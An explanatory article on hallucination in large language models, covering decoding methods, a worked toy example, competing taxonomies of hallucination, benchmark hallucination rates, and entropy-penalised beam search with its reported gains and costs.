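# Hallucination in large language models, and why sampling makes it harder to control than beam search

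## How a language model turns probabilities into text

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a piece of text continues, and chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude write their answers by making that prediction repeatedly. The answers are fluent whether or not they are true. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three assistants in November 2025 what PGGB stands for. GPT-5 offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings, Claude Sonnet 4.5 named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". PGGB stands for the Production Guild of Great Britain. Researchers call such output hallucination, which OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* defines as "plausible but false statements generated by language models".

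Several early remedies for hallucination relied on beam search, a procedure that keeps several candidate texts and returns the one with the best score. Chat models have to write open-ended text quickly, so they instead build a single answer by choosing each piece at random according to the model's probabilities. Beam search uses the same probabilities to score its candidates. Researchers disagree about how much the change from beam search to random sampling matters.

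### Tokens and the chain rule

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands. The pieces may not be ones a reader would recognise. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DEEPSEEK, split into D/EEP/SEE/K. According to the paper, this split is one reason why DeepSeek-V3, in ten trials, gave the number of Ds in the word as two or three.

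Given the text so far, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities add up to 1 and form the next-token distribution. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given "So long and thanks for" assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To produce text, a program picks one of these tokens, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. Every choice, including a bad one, becomes part of the context for all later choices.

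The probability of a whole answer follows from the chain rule. Write x for the prompt and y₁, y₂, … yₙ for the tokens of the answer y. Then

p(y | x) = ∏ᵢ p(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

The probability of a text given a prompt is the probability of its first token given the prompt, multiplied by the probability of the second token given the prompt and the first token, and so on to the last token. The result is the model's estimate of how likely the text is as a continuation of the prompt. It does not measure how likely the text is to be true. The two can be correlated, and much of the dispute over hallucination is about how strongly.

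The model supplies these probabilities and nothing more. Decoding is the procedure that turns them into text.

### Greedy decoding and beam search

Take a question about the birthday of an invented person, and a model with a vocabulary of only five tokens: May, June, July, 1 and 2. An answer consists of a month and then a day. The model gives these probabilities, with zero for every token not listed:

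| Text so far | Next-token distribution |
|---|---|
| The question | May 0.50, June 0.40, July 0.10 |
| The question, then May | 1: 0.55, 2: 0.45 |
| The question, then June | 1: 0.95, 2: 0.05 |
| The question, then July | 1: 0.50, 2: 0.50 |

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. It picks May (0.50), then 1 (0.55), and returns "May 1", which has probability 0.50 × 0.55 = 0.275.

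The most likely answer is "June 1", with probability 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.38. Greedy decoding misses it because "June" was the second most likely choice at the first step. Once greedy decoding has chosen "May", it cannot go back, a weakness that the University of Toronto (2026) describes in lecture slides on machine translation as having no "undo".

Scoring every possible answer would avoid the problem, and this is easy with six possible answers. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token answers. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) note in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that finding the single most likely text is intractable for modern language models, and that common practice is to use beam search instead.

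Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial texts, or paths, at each step. With a width of 2 it runs like this on the birthday question:

1. It ranks the three months, keeps May (0.50) and June (0.40), and drops July.
2. It extends both survivors with every possible day. This gives June 1 (0.38), May 1 (0.275), May 2 (0.225) and June 2 (0.02).
3. It keeps the top two of these, June 1 and May 1, and returns June 1.

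In practice, programs add the logarithms of probabilities, because a product of hundreds of small numbers becomes too small for a computer to store accurately. This doesn't change the ranking: with natural logarithms, June 1 scores −0.97 and May 1 scores −1.29. The Toronto slides give five to ten as the usual beam width. Beam search may still miss the likeliest text, because it can drop a path that ranks low early on but would have ranked highest by the end. It also takes more computation than greedy decoding. Greedy decoding ran the model on two contexts here (the question, and the question followed by May), while beam search needed a third, the question followed by June.

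### Sampling, temperature and truncation

Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability. A program can do this by dividing the range from 0 to 1 into one stretch per token, each as long as that token's probability, and choosing the token whose stretch contains a randomly generated number. On the first step of the birthday question, May covers 0 to 0.50, June 0.50 to 0.90 and July the rest. If the random numbers on one run are 0.31 and 0.72, the first lands on May and the second, which is above 0.55, lands on 2, so the answer is "May 2". On another run with the same model and question, the numbers are 0.64 and 0.20, and the answer is "June 1".

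Real systems show the same pattern. In a test also reported in Kalai and Nachum's 2025 preprint, the team asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, requesting an answer only if the model knew it. It replied "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01", all wrong.

Programs rarely sample from the raw distribution. The usual first adjustment is temperature, a number T that sharpens or flattens the next-token probabilities before the draw. The network's raw output is a score uᵥ for each token v, and the ordinary probabilities come from exponentiating the scores and dividing by their total. With temperature, the program first divides every score by T:

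p_T(v) = exp(uᵥ / T) / Σ_w exp(u_w / T)

Temperature T raises each original probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1 (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026, *The Well-Tempered Classifier*). At T = 0.5 the probabilities are squared, so after rescaling, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 become about 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02. At T = 2 their square roots are taken, and they become about 0.43, 0.38 and 0.19. The order of the tokens never changes. As T grows, the distribution approaches an even spread. As T approaches zero, all the probability moves to the top token, which is why greedy decoding is also called temperature zero.

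Temperature acts on one step at a time, so lowering it leads to the greedy answer, "May 1", even though "June 1" is the most likely answer. Applying the same formula to whole answers would lead to "June 1", but the denominator would then be a sum over every possible text, and as before, there are too many to compute.

The second common adjustment removes the least probable tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities and draws from those. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, keeps the smallest set of tokens, the nucleus, whose probabilities add up to at least p. Holtzman et al. proposed it because the number of suitable tokens varies from step to step. A small k makes the text bland when dozens or hundreds of tokens would fit, while a large k includes unsuitable tokens when only one or two fit. They report that the nucleus usually holds between one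 and a thousand tokens.

In the toy model, top-p sampling with p = 0.8 keeps May and June at the first step, since their probabilities total 0.90, and rescales them to 0.56 and 0.44. After May, neither day reaches 0.8 alone, so both stay. After June, the token 1 has a probability of 0.95, so it is the only candidate left. Top-k with k = 2 would instead keep both days after June, including the one with a probability of 0.05.

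The chance that each procedure returns each answer, in per cent, comes out as follows:

| Answer | Greedy | Beam search, width 2 | Plain sampling | Sampling, T = 0.5 | Nucleus, p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1 | 100 | 0 | 27.5 | 35.7 | 30.6 |
| May 2 | 0 | 0 | 22.5 | 23.9 | 25.0 |
| June 1 | 0 | 100 | 38.0 | 38.0 | 44.4 |
| June 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| July 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.0 | 1.2 | 0 |
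| July 2 | 0 | 0 | 5.0 | 1.2 | 0 |

The values in these columns do not depend on the person's actual birthday. If it is June 1, beam search is always right, greedy decoding is never right, and plain sampling is right 38% of the time. If it is May 2, beam search and greedy decoding each repeat one wrong date on every run, while plain sampling is right slightly more than 20% of the time. If it is in October, no decoder can be right, because the model gives October zero probability.

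### Entropy

The two second steps in the example differ in a way worth measuring. After June the model puts nearly everything on one token, and after May it is close to a coin flip. Entropy expresses this as a single number:

H = −Σᵥ p(v) log₂ p(v)

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. For the peaked distribution after June, H = −(0.95 log₂ 0.95 + 0.05 log₂ 0.05) ≈ 0.29 bits. For the flat one after May, H = −(0.55 log₂ 0.55 + 0.45 log₂ 0.45) ≈ 0.99 bits, just below the 1 bit of a fair coin. An even spread over 50,000 tokens would have an entropy of 15.6 bits. When entropy is very low, almost all the probability is on one token, and every procedure described so far will nearly always pick it, so the choice of decoder makes little difference.

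One can also compute entropy over whole answers. The six birthdays, with their plain-sampling probabilities, have an entropy of about 2.07 bits.

Raising the temperature always raises the entropy of a single step, unless the candidates are already equally likely, but it may not raise the entropy of a whole text. Mattei and Loureiro construct a small counterexample in which a model writes two tokens, each either 0 or 1. The first is nearly a coin flip. If the model picks the slightly likelier value, the second token is nearly a coin flip too; otherwise, the second is almost certain. Lowering the temperature makes the likelier first value more common, so more runs reach the nearly even second choice. Over a certain range of temperatures, this adds more variety than the lower temperature removes from the individual choices. The effect in the example is small, and they leave open whether it matters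 in real models, but it is a reason not to assume that a higher temperature will always make a model's answers more varied.

### Calibration, base models and post-training

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability, and calibration describes whether those probabilities match how often its answers are correct. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain. Similarly, a language model is well calibrated if about 38% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.38 are correct. A model can be well calibrated without having useful knowledge. If it gave each of the 365 days a probability of 1/365 of being a stranger's birthday, it would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help identify the date.

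Mattei and Loureiro distinguish two senses of calibration for language models. Next-token calibration concerns the probability of the next piece of text, while semantic calibration concerns answers to questions. The two differ because different strings of tokens, such as "May 1" and "the first of May", can have the same meaning. A model is uncertain about the date if it spreads its probability over many different dates, but not if it spreads it over many phrasings of the same one.

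A model's calibration depends on its stage of training. The first stage, pretraining, produces a base model by training the network to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Given a question, a base model continues the text as similar text tends to continue, which may be with an answer or another question. Post-training then turns the base model into a chat assistant. It usually begins with instruction tuning, which Jurafsky and Martin describe as continuing to train the model on instructions paired with appropriate responses. Reinforcement learning often follows, and raises the probability of responses that score well with human raters or automatic graders.

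Post-training changes the model's next-token probabilities before decoding begins. *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compares the average next-token entropy of Meta's Llama-2-7B base model with that of its chat version. Entropy was 1.05 in the base model and 0.27 in the chat version on school mathematics problems, and 2.37 and 0.52 on news text. Both models are small and date from 2023, but a drop to about a quarter is a large change in the decoder's input. Post-training also tends to make calibration worse. In OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, reprinted in the 2025 preprint, the base model's probabilities match its success rate well, but the match is looser after reinforcement learning.

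### One path or several

Beam search finishes the birthday question with two scored answers, June 1 at 0.38 and May 1 at 0.275. A program can then check how narrow the lead is, rescore both answers by another standard, or return the runner-up. A sampler that has drawn "May 2" has only that answer and the probabilities at the two steps it passed through, which include 0.40 for June. It never ran the model on the question followed by June, so it has no record that the model assigns almost all the probability to one day on that branch. Further runs could fill this gap, but they would take more computation.

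What information is lost when a model samples one path instead of keeping a ranked set of paths, and would that information have helped to tell a true answer from a false one?

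## What counts as a hallucination, and how hallucinations are classified

Telling a true answer from a false one requires something to compare the answer with. Early hallucination researchers studied programs that summarised an article or translated a sentence, so they could compare the output with the original text. A chat model asked for a stranger's birthday has no such text. The meaning of "hallucination" changed as models moved from summarising to answering questions.

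### From unfaithful summaries to plausible falsehoods

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) traces the term to computer vision, where "hallucinating" meant something useful, such as adding plausible detail to a blurry image. Image captioning researchers later used the word for the error of mentioning an object that is not in the picture, and text generation researchers adopted it in a similar sense. Ji and colleagues say the standard definition is output that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content".

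What counts as the source depends on the task. In summarisation it is the article, and in generating sports reports from match statistics it is the table of statistics. Most translation researchers use a stricter definition and call output a hallucination only if it has nothing to do with the original sentence.

Under the standard definition, even a true statement can be a hallucination. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) discuss a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London. The article doesn't give the year of the election, but the journalist's summary and one of the machine summaries both correctly place it in 2016. Maynez and colleagues count the year as a hallucination in both summaries. They don't consider it a fault, because they think a summary may draw on background knowledge as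 long as the additions are true.

Most questions to a chat model come without a document, so there is often nothing for the answer to be unfaithful to, and most of the errors users encounter are factual. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) gives this as a reason for redrawing the categories. OpenAI's definition, "plausible but false statements", doesn't mention a source. The invented meanings of PGGB are hallucinations in this newer sense because PGGB doesn't stand for any of them.

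### The main classifications

The oldest scheme sorts errors by their relation to the source. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents what the source contains, while an extrinsic one adds something that the source neither supports nor contradicts. In the London article, Sadiq Khan is Labour's likely candidate, but one system's summary called him a "former London mayor". This error is intrinsic because the article mentions both the man and the office, and the system combined them wrongly. Another summary renamed Goldsmith "Nigel", which is extrinsic because that name doesn't appear in the article. Ji and colleagues apply the same division to translation. If a Chinese sentence means that Michael went to the bookstore on Thursday, the translation "Jerry didn't go to the bookstore" is intrinsic, and "Michael happily went to the bookstore with his friend" is extrinsic.

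Huang and colleagues ask instead which standard the output violates. Factuality hallucinations clash with the world. Some contradict a known fact, such as the claim that Thomas Edison developed the first practical telephone. Others are fabrications, such as the claim that building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal for which there is no evidence. Faithfulness hallucinations depart from what the user supplied, or from the rest of the answer, and come in three types:

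- Instruction inconsistency: a user asks for a Spanish translation of "What is the capital of France?" and the model replies that the capital is Paris.
- Context inconsistency: a supplied text puts the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, and the summary moves it to the mountains.
- Logical inconsistency: the last line of a solution does not follow from the steps above it.

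Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, classify hallucinations by what the output conflicts with. An input-conflicting hallucination contradicts what the user supplied, as when a model summarizing a passage about a friend named Hill calls him Lucas. A context-conflicting hallucination contradicts the model's own earlier output, as when an answer about the commissioner of the NBA, the American basketball league, begins with Adam Silver and ends with his predecessor, Stern. A fact-conflicting hallucination contradicts known facts, as when a model names Urraca of Castile as the mother of Afonso II of Portugal, whose mother was Dulce of Barcelona. Huang and colleagues use "context" differently, to mean the text the user supplied. To have a workable rule, Zhang and colleagues also count everything unverifiable as fact-conflicting, though they grant that many people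 wouldn't call an untested idea for a research paper a hallucination.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of hallucination tests, keeps the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but gives "extrinsic" a second sense: output that is inconsistent with the model's training data and that the prompt can neither support nor refute. Its example is a model that describes the collection of a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist. The year 2016 in the London summary is extrinsic in the sense used by Maynez and colleagues, but not in this one if the training data contains the date of the election.

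Bang and colleagues want to separate hallucination from factual error. Suppose a model's training data ends in September 2023, and a user asks in December 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics took place. The answer "Tokyo" is false, but they don't count it as a hallucination because it matches what the model learned. If the prompt contains a document that puts the 2024 Olympics on Mars, and the user asks where they took place according to the document, the true answer "Paris" is a hallucination because it contradicts the document. This scheme gives a fixed reference, whereas people may dispute what is true. But outsiders can rarely search the training data of a commercial model, so Bang and colleagues have to use Wikipedia as a stand-in, assuming that most advanced models trained on it, and ask about invented things that no training data could contain.

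### One wrong date under four schemes

Suppose a model writes that regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2021. Ji and colleagues use this error as an example; the US regulator approved the vaccine in 2019. The label depends on the scheme and on what the prompt contained:

| Prompt | Relation to the source | Factuality or faithfulness | Conflict with input, context or fact | Relation to prompt and training data (HalluLens) |
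|---|---|---|---|---|
| An article that gives 2019 | Intrinsic | Faithfulness, and also factuality | Input, and also fact | Intrinsic |
| A question and no article | Intrinsic, if world knowledge is the source | Factuality | Fact | Extrinsic, if the training data gives 2019 |
| An article that wrongly gives 2021 | Not a hallucination | Factuality | Fact | Not a hallucination |

The middle row is the usual situation for a chat model, and the two intrinsic/extrinsic schemes give it opposite labels. Ji and colleagues report that work on question answering mostly treats world knowledge as the source, so a wrong answer contradicts the source and is intrinsic. Bang and colleagues count only a conflict with the prompt as intrinsic.

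*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) interprets such overlaps as a sign that the field is still defining its terms, and two papers from 2026 still define hallucination differently. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) divides hallucinations into factuality and faithfulness types, while *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) treats hallucination and factuality as separate concepts, as Bang and colleagues do.

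### The dispute over the word

Some researchers object to the word "hallucination". Ji and colleagues defend the comparison with psychology, arguing that a hallucination feels real to the person who has it, and hallucinated text likewise seems to be based on something real. *AI Hallucinations* (2024), whose subtitle calls the term a misnomer, collects dozens of inconsistent definitions. In one, hallucination is text unrelated to the input, and in another it is "factually incorrect or non-existent content".

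"Hallucination" remains the usual term, but some people prefer "confabulation" because a hallucination is a false perception and a language model perceives nothing. Confabulation is the clinical term for filling gaps in memory with invented material, without intending to deceive, which seems a closer match. In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued for "bullshit", in Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without regard for truth. They objected that the other two terms suggest a malfunction, when the model produces true and false sentences in the same way. This last point is correct about decoding, as the birthday example showed.

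### How hallucination rates are measured

Different definitions give different hallucination rates, even for the same text. Maynez and colleagues took 500 BBC articles and had three annotators check one-sentence summaries from four systems, along with the journalists' own. They counted a summary as hallucinated if all three annotators marked at least one word in it as unsupported by the article. By this definition, between 73% and 79% of the machine summaries were hallucinated, depending on the system, and so were 77% of the journalists'. The journalists' rate was high because the BBC's summaries are the opening sentences of its stories, which often contain facts that the rest of the article doesn't repeat. If true additions don't count as hallucinations, the best system's rate falls from 73% to 65%.

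For chat models, a widely quoted figure comes from AA-Omniscience (Jackson, Keating et al., 2025), a test by Artificial Analysis, a firm that evaluates AI models. The test consists of short factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. The model gets no documents or search tool and is told to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. A second model grades the answers. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million British thermal units per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct, 28.0 is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts as an abstention.

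With c correct answers, p partially correct, i incorrect and a abstentions, the test yields two main scores:

Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate measures how often a model answers wrongly instead of abstaining, among the questions it fails to get right. The denominator excludes correct answers, so the rate is not the share of all answers that are false.

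Leading models differ widely by this measure. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The firm's late-October article on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reported 11% for that model, 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers. The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at maximum effort, and Gemini 4 Carbon ran at high effort.

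It would be a mistake to read 59% as "wrong more than half the time". The firm's leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, before it included GPT-6.2, listed Claude Fable 5.1 with 68% of answers correct and an index of 46. If the index is the share correct minus the share incorrect, the model was wrong on 22% of all questions. That is 22 of the 32 in every hundred that it didn't get right, a hallucination rate of about 69%. The same arithmetic works for two other models, starting from their rates and their index scores (48 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon). In per cent, rounded:

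| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Partly correct or abstained | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11 |

Claude Fable 5.1 answers the most questions correctly, but it also guesses the most. Gemini 4 Carbon answers fewer correctly and usually declines to answer the rest. A model that answers few questions correctly can have a low hallucination rate and still be wrong often. In results published by Jackson and colleagues in 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26%, but it answered only 16% of the questions correctly, so it was wrong on about 22% of all questions. Claude Fable 5.1 is wrong on the same share, although its hallucination rate is well over twice as high.

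Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the question set in October, removing questions that had become too easy and correcting ambiguous ones, so rates from different years should be compared with care. GPT-5 had a rate of 81% on the old set, and the drop to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra may be partly due to the new questions. The rate alone is also easy to game, because a model that abstained from every question would score 0%. Its index would also be 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the 2025 results. Artificial Analysis now scores accuracy and the hallucination rate as separate components of its overall ranking of models (*Intelligence Benchmarking*).

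These figures compare one model with another without isolating the effect of the decoding method, so we can't tell from the gap between 4% and 59% whether sampling produces more hallucinations than beam search.

### Which errors a program can check during decoding

The classes matter for control because they determine what a program can check a candidate against. A faithfulness error is a mismatch between two texts, both of which the program has. Maynez and colleagues trained a classifier to judge whether one text follows from another, and used it to choose among the summaries that the four systems had written for each article. This raised the share of faithful summaries to 31.5%, from 26.9% for the best single system. The gain is modest, but three of the four systems were clearly weaker than the best one, which limited the classifier's options. They noted that a program could also use the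 classifier's score during decoding, because it requires only the article and the candidate. The score can't be the only criterion, since a program could get a perfect score by copying the article's first sentence.

The same classifier was worse at detecting falsehood. Its scores had a correlation of 0.26 with the annotators' judgements of factual truth, compared with 0.43 for faithfulness. This is unsurprising, because the article often can't show whether an addition is true. *Improved Beam Search for Hallucination Mitigation in Abstractive Summarization* (2022) makes the same distinction, noting that a checking model can detect contradictions of the input document but can't verify extrinsic additions from the document alone. A summariser can avoid this problem by rejecting everything the article doesn't support, though it would then also reject a correct "2016". This rule doesn't work for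 a chat model answering a question without a source document, because it would reject every answer.

Zhang and colleagues say fact-conflicting hallucinations are harder to deal with partly because there is no authoritative reference to check claims against. Many databases could serve, but a program would have to pick the right one for each prompt and each claim. Retrieval, which means searching for relevant documents and adding them to the prompt, turns part of the problem back into whether the answer is faithful to those documents. A faithful answer repeats a document's errors, so if the document wrongly gives 2021, the answer does too.

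If the prompt for the birthday question includes a biography with the date of birth, a program can check beam search's two finished answers against it and discard any that are wrong. If the prompt contains only the question, the program can judge the answers only by the model's probabilities.

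## The view that hallucination can be reduced by searching for more certain text

A model's probabilities may show where an answer is likely to be false, even when a program has no other information. A model that has learned a fact usually puts most of its probability on one continuation. If it hasn't learned the fact, it still has to produce a next token, and its probability tends to spread over several plausible ones, most of them wrong. False tokens should therefore occur mainly at high-entropy steps, and a decoder that follows several paths can prefer one that avoids those steps.

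Xiao and Wang (2021), in *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation*, turned this idea into a change to beam search. Their argument starts from a single step. Call F the set of tokens that would be false in the current context. A decoder that samples from the raw distribution hallucinates at that step with a probability equal to the total probability of F. Entropy is a sum with one term per token, so it divides into a part for the acceptable tokens and a part for the false ones:

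H = −Σ_{v not in F} p(v) log p(v) − Σ_{v in F} p(v) log p(v)

The part of the entropy that comes from acceptable tokens is harmless, since it may only reflect a choice between "sofa" and "couch". The part that comes from false tokens must be close to zero if the risk of hallucination is close to zero, but it can also be zero when the model is certain and wrong. If a single false token has a probability of 1, its term is zero because the logarithm of 1 is zero. So we can't tell from the mathematics alone how often high entropy goes with falsehood.

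### Entropy and false tokens

Xiao and Wang trained four image-captioning models on MSCOCO, a large set of photographs with human captions. They grouped the object words in the models' captions by the entropy of the model's prediction for each word, and counted how many named something not in the picture. In all four models, the share of false objects rose with entropy. They also checked verbs by hand, and found that at most 3% were wrong where entropy was below 0.8, compared with between 22% and 44% where it was above 4.0. In one of their hand-picked examples, a model wrote "cake" with an entropy of 0.09 for a wedding cake, and with an entropy of 5.29 for a picture with candles in the background.

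They found a wider gap for whole sentences in a second task, where a model wrote one-sentence descriptions of Wikipedia tables. Human judges found 99% of the least uncertain sentences faithful to the table, against 79% of those in the middle and 41% of the most uncertain. But only 46% of the most uncertain sentences were fluent, so high entropy was a sign of bad writing as well as of hallucination.

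In summaries, entropy is the strongest sign of a hallucination at the hallucination's first token. Van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022) measured this for two summarisers in *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, using the 500 BBC articles that Maynez and colleagues had annotated. In one summariser, average entropy was 3.1 at the first token of a hallucinated phrase and 2.4 at supported tokens; in the other, it was 4.2 and 3.8. Entropy fell back to roughly the ordinary level for the rest of the phrase, so a decoder that relies on it has to act early, before the model writes the first token of a wrong name, for example.

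Recent work finds the same link in newer systems. *First Logit Boosting* (2026) reports higher entropy at hallucinated nouns in image descriptions. *Beyond the Context Window* (2026) examined 2,000 answers based on retrieved documents and found a correlation of 0.85 between entropy and the hallucination rate. The documents supported 94% of low-entropy answers, while 72% of high-entropy answers were hallucinated. Of 100 high-entropy failures inspected by hand, 67 came from retrieval errors, in which the top passage was on the right subject but contradicted the facts, so high entropy was partly a sign of bad documents. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) combined the average and maximum token entropy of a single answer into one score. Across eight question-answering benchmarks and ten models, this score detected hallucinations about as well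 as methods that need many samples.

The link between entropy and hallucination doesn't hold everywhere. *CrossHallu* (2026) tested six models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In English, the hallucinated and correct answers differed noticeably in entropy, but in Arabic their entropies overlapped substantially for most of the models.

For a search to help, a better path also has to exist. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) suggests that one often does. The paper studied nine chat models from the Qwen and Llama families under greedy decoding, and found entropy near zero at most steps, with sharp spikes at a few. In 16% to 47% of the hallucinated answers, depending on the model, the correct concept had a probability of at least 0.2. Often that probability was split among several tokens that could each have begun the correct answer, so none of them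 stood out. The most likely of these tokens had about a third of the probability it had in comparable correct answers. Like greedy decoding, beam search ranks tokens separately, so it could miss some of the same answers.

### Separating ignorance from variety

High entropy can have causes unrelated to hallucination. *Entropy-Tree* (2026) points out that models are often uncertain at words such as "the" and "it", where only the structure of the sentence is undecided. Researchers call uncertainty aleatoric when it comes from real variety in the data, and epistemic when it comes from what the model hasn't learned. More training data can reduce epistemic uncertainty, as *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) explains, but uncertainty will remain when a question has several good answers.

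The entropy of one model's distribution mixes the two. To separate them, Xiao and Wang trained five models with the same architecture, a technique called a deep ensemble. Where the training data settles what comes next, the five should agree. Where it doesn't, each may fill the gap differently. Write p₁ to p₅ for their next-token distributions and p for the average of the five. Then

total uncertainty = H(p)

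aleatoric uncertainty = (1/5) Σₘ H(pₘ)

epistemic uncertainty = H(p) − (1/5) Σₘ H(pₘ)

Aleatoric uncertainty is the average entropy of the individual models' predictions, and epistemic uncertainty is the extra entropy that appears when those predictions are averaged. Xiao and Wang illustrate this with three predictions over three tokens. If every prediction gives each token a probability of one third, the average prediction does too, and its entropy of 1.58 bits is all aleatoric. If each prediction instead gives a different token a probability of 0.98, the average prediction and its entropy stay the same, but each prediction alone has an entropy of only 0.16 bits. The other 1.42 bits are epistemic because they come from disagreement between the predictions.

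In all four captioning models, hallucination correlated more strongly with epistemic uncertainty (0.27 to 0.36) than with aleatoric uncertainty (0.13 to 0.30). These correlations are weak, since even the strongest accounts for only about 13% of the variation in whether an object is hallucinated.

### Uncertainty-aware beam search

Ordinary beam search ranks each partial text y by its log probability given the input x. Xiao and Wang subtract a penalty:

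score(y) = log p(y | x) − λ u(y | x)

Here u is the uncertainty accumulated along the path, which can be total, aleatoric or epistemic, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0 this is ordinary beam search. With the epistemic penalty, each step works as follows:

1. The program runs all five models on every path in the beam and averages their next-token distributions.
2. It computes how far the five disagree about the next token of each path, multiplies this by λ, and subtracts the result from that path's score.
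3. It extends and ranks the paths as ordinary beam search does, but with the reduced scores.

Suppose the probabilities in the birthday example are averages over five models, and λ is 10. After "May", all five models give 0.55 to the 1st and 0.45 to the 2nd. The day is uncertain, but the epistemic uncertainty is zero because the models give the same probabilities. After "June", four models give 0.99 to the 1st and the fifth gives 0.79. The average is still 0.95, but the disagreement is 0.051 with natural logarithms, so the penalty is 0.51. June 1 falls from −0.97 to −1.48, while May 1 stays at −1.29 and becomes the answer. (Any disagreement about the month lowers both scores by the same amount.) A penalty on total entropy would have favoured June 1 instead, because the averaged distribution is much more peaked after "June".

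The method relies on the general tendency of models to disagree where they lack knowledge, and nothing in this example makes May 1 more likely to be true. Xiao and Wang also acknowledge that uncertainty is a property of the context, not of the token chosen, so after "May" the 1st and the 2nd carry the same penalty. The penalty can move a search from one path to another, but it has no effect when only one path is followed.

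### What the penalty gained and what it cost

Xiao and Wang report detailed caption results for one of their four architectures:

| Penalty | λ | Objects mentioned | Hallucinated objects (%) | Generic captions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7,328 | 5.5 | 0 |
| Epistemic | 20 | 7,078 | 4.9 | 0.2 |
| Epistemic | 40 | 6,912 | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Epistemic | 80 | 6,493 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Aleatoric | 1 | 6,800 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
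| Aleatoric | 4 | 4,349 | 4.1 | 28.4 |

The values of λ are not comparable between the two penalties, because the epistemic values are much smaller to begin with. At its strongest, the epistemic penalty cut the hallucination rate by about a third, but the captions also mentioned fewer objects overall. The percentages imply roughly 170 fewer false objects and 670 fewer correct ones, or about four correct objects lost for every false one. This may be acceptable, since the human captions for the same pictures mentioned only 6,114 objects. The strong aleatoric penalty removed about twelve correct objects for every false one. More than a quarter of its captions were generic, such as "there is no image here to provide a caption for". A stock sentence has low entropy at every step, so a decoder that penalises all entropy will favour it.

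A strong penalty also made the wording worse. For one picture, ordinary beam search produced "a vase filled with flowers sitting on top of a table", although there was no table. At λ = 20 the caption became "a vase filled with lots of white flowers", which removed the error and added a correct detail. At λ = 80 the caption became "there is a vase that has flowers in it". For another picture, the strong penalty produced "a cutting board that has a bunch on it". In all four architectures, the captions became less similar to the human ones as the penalty grew, though the epistemic penalty gave the best trade-off.

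The results on table descriptions were less encouraging. Human judges rated 100 sentences at each setting, and BLEU measures overlap with a reference sentence on a scale from 0 to 100:

| λ | Faithful (%) | Fluent (%) | Covers less than the reference (%) | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79 | 92 | 34 | 40.1 |
| 10 | 84 | 83 | 41 | 33.6 |
| 20 | 80 | 73 | 52 | 27.4 |

With 100 sentences per setting, a rise from 79 to 84 could easily be chance, and it almost disappeared at λ = 20. The fall in fluency from 92% to 73% is too large to dismiss as chance, so the evidence for the loss of fluency is stronger than that for the improvement.

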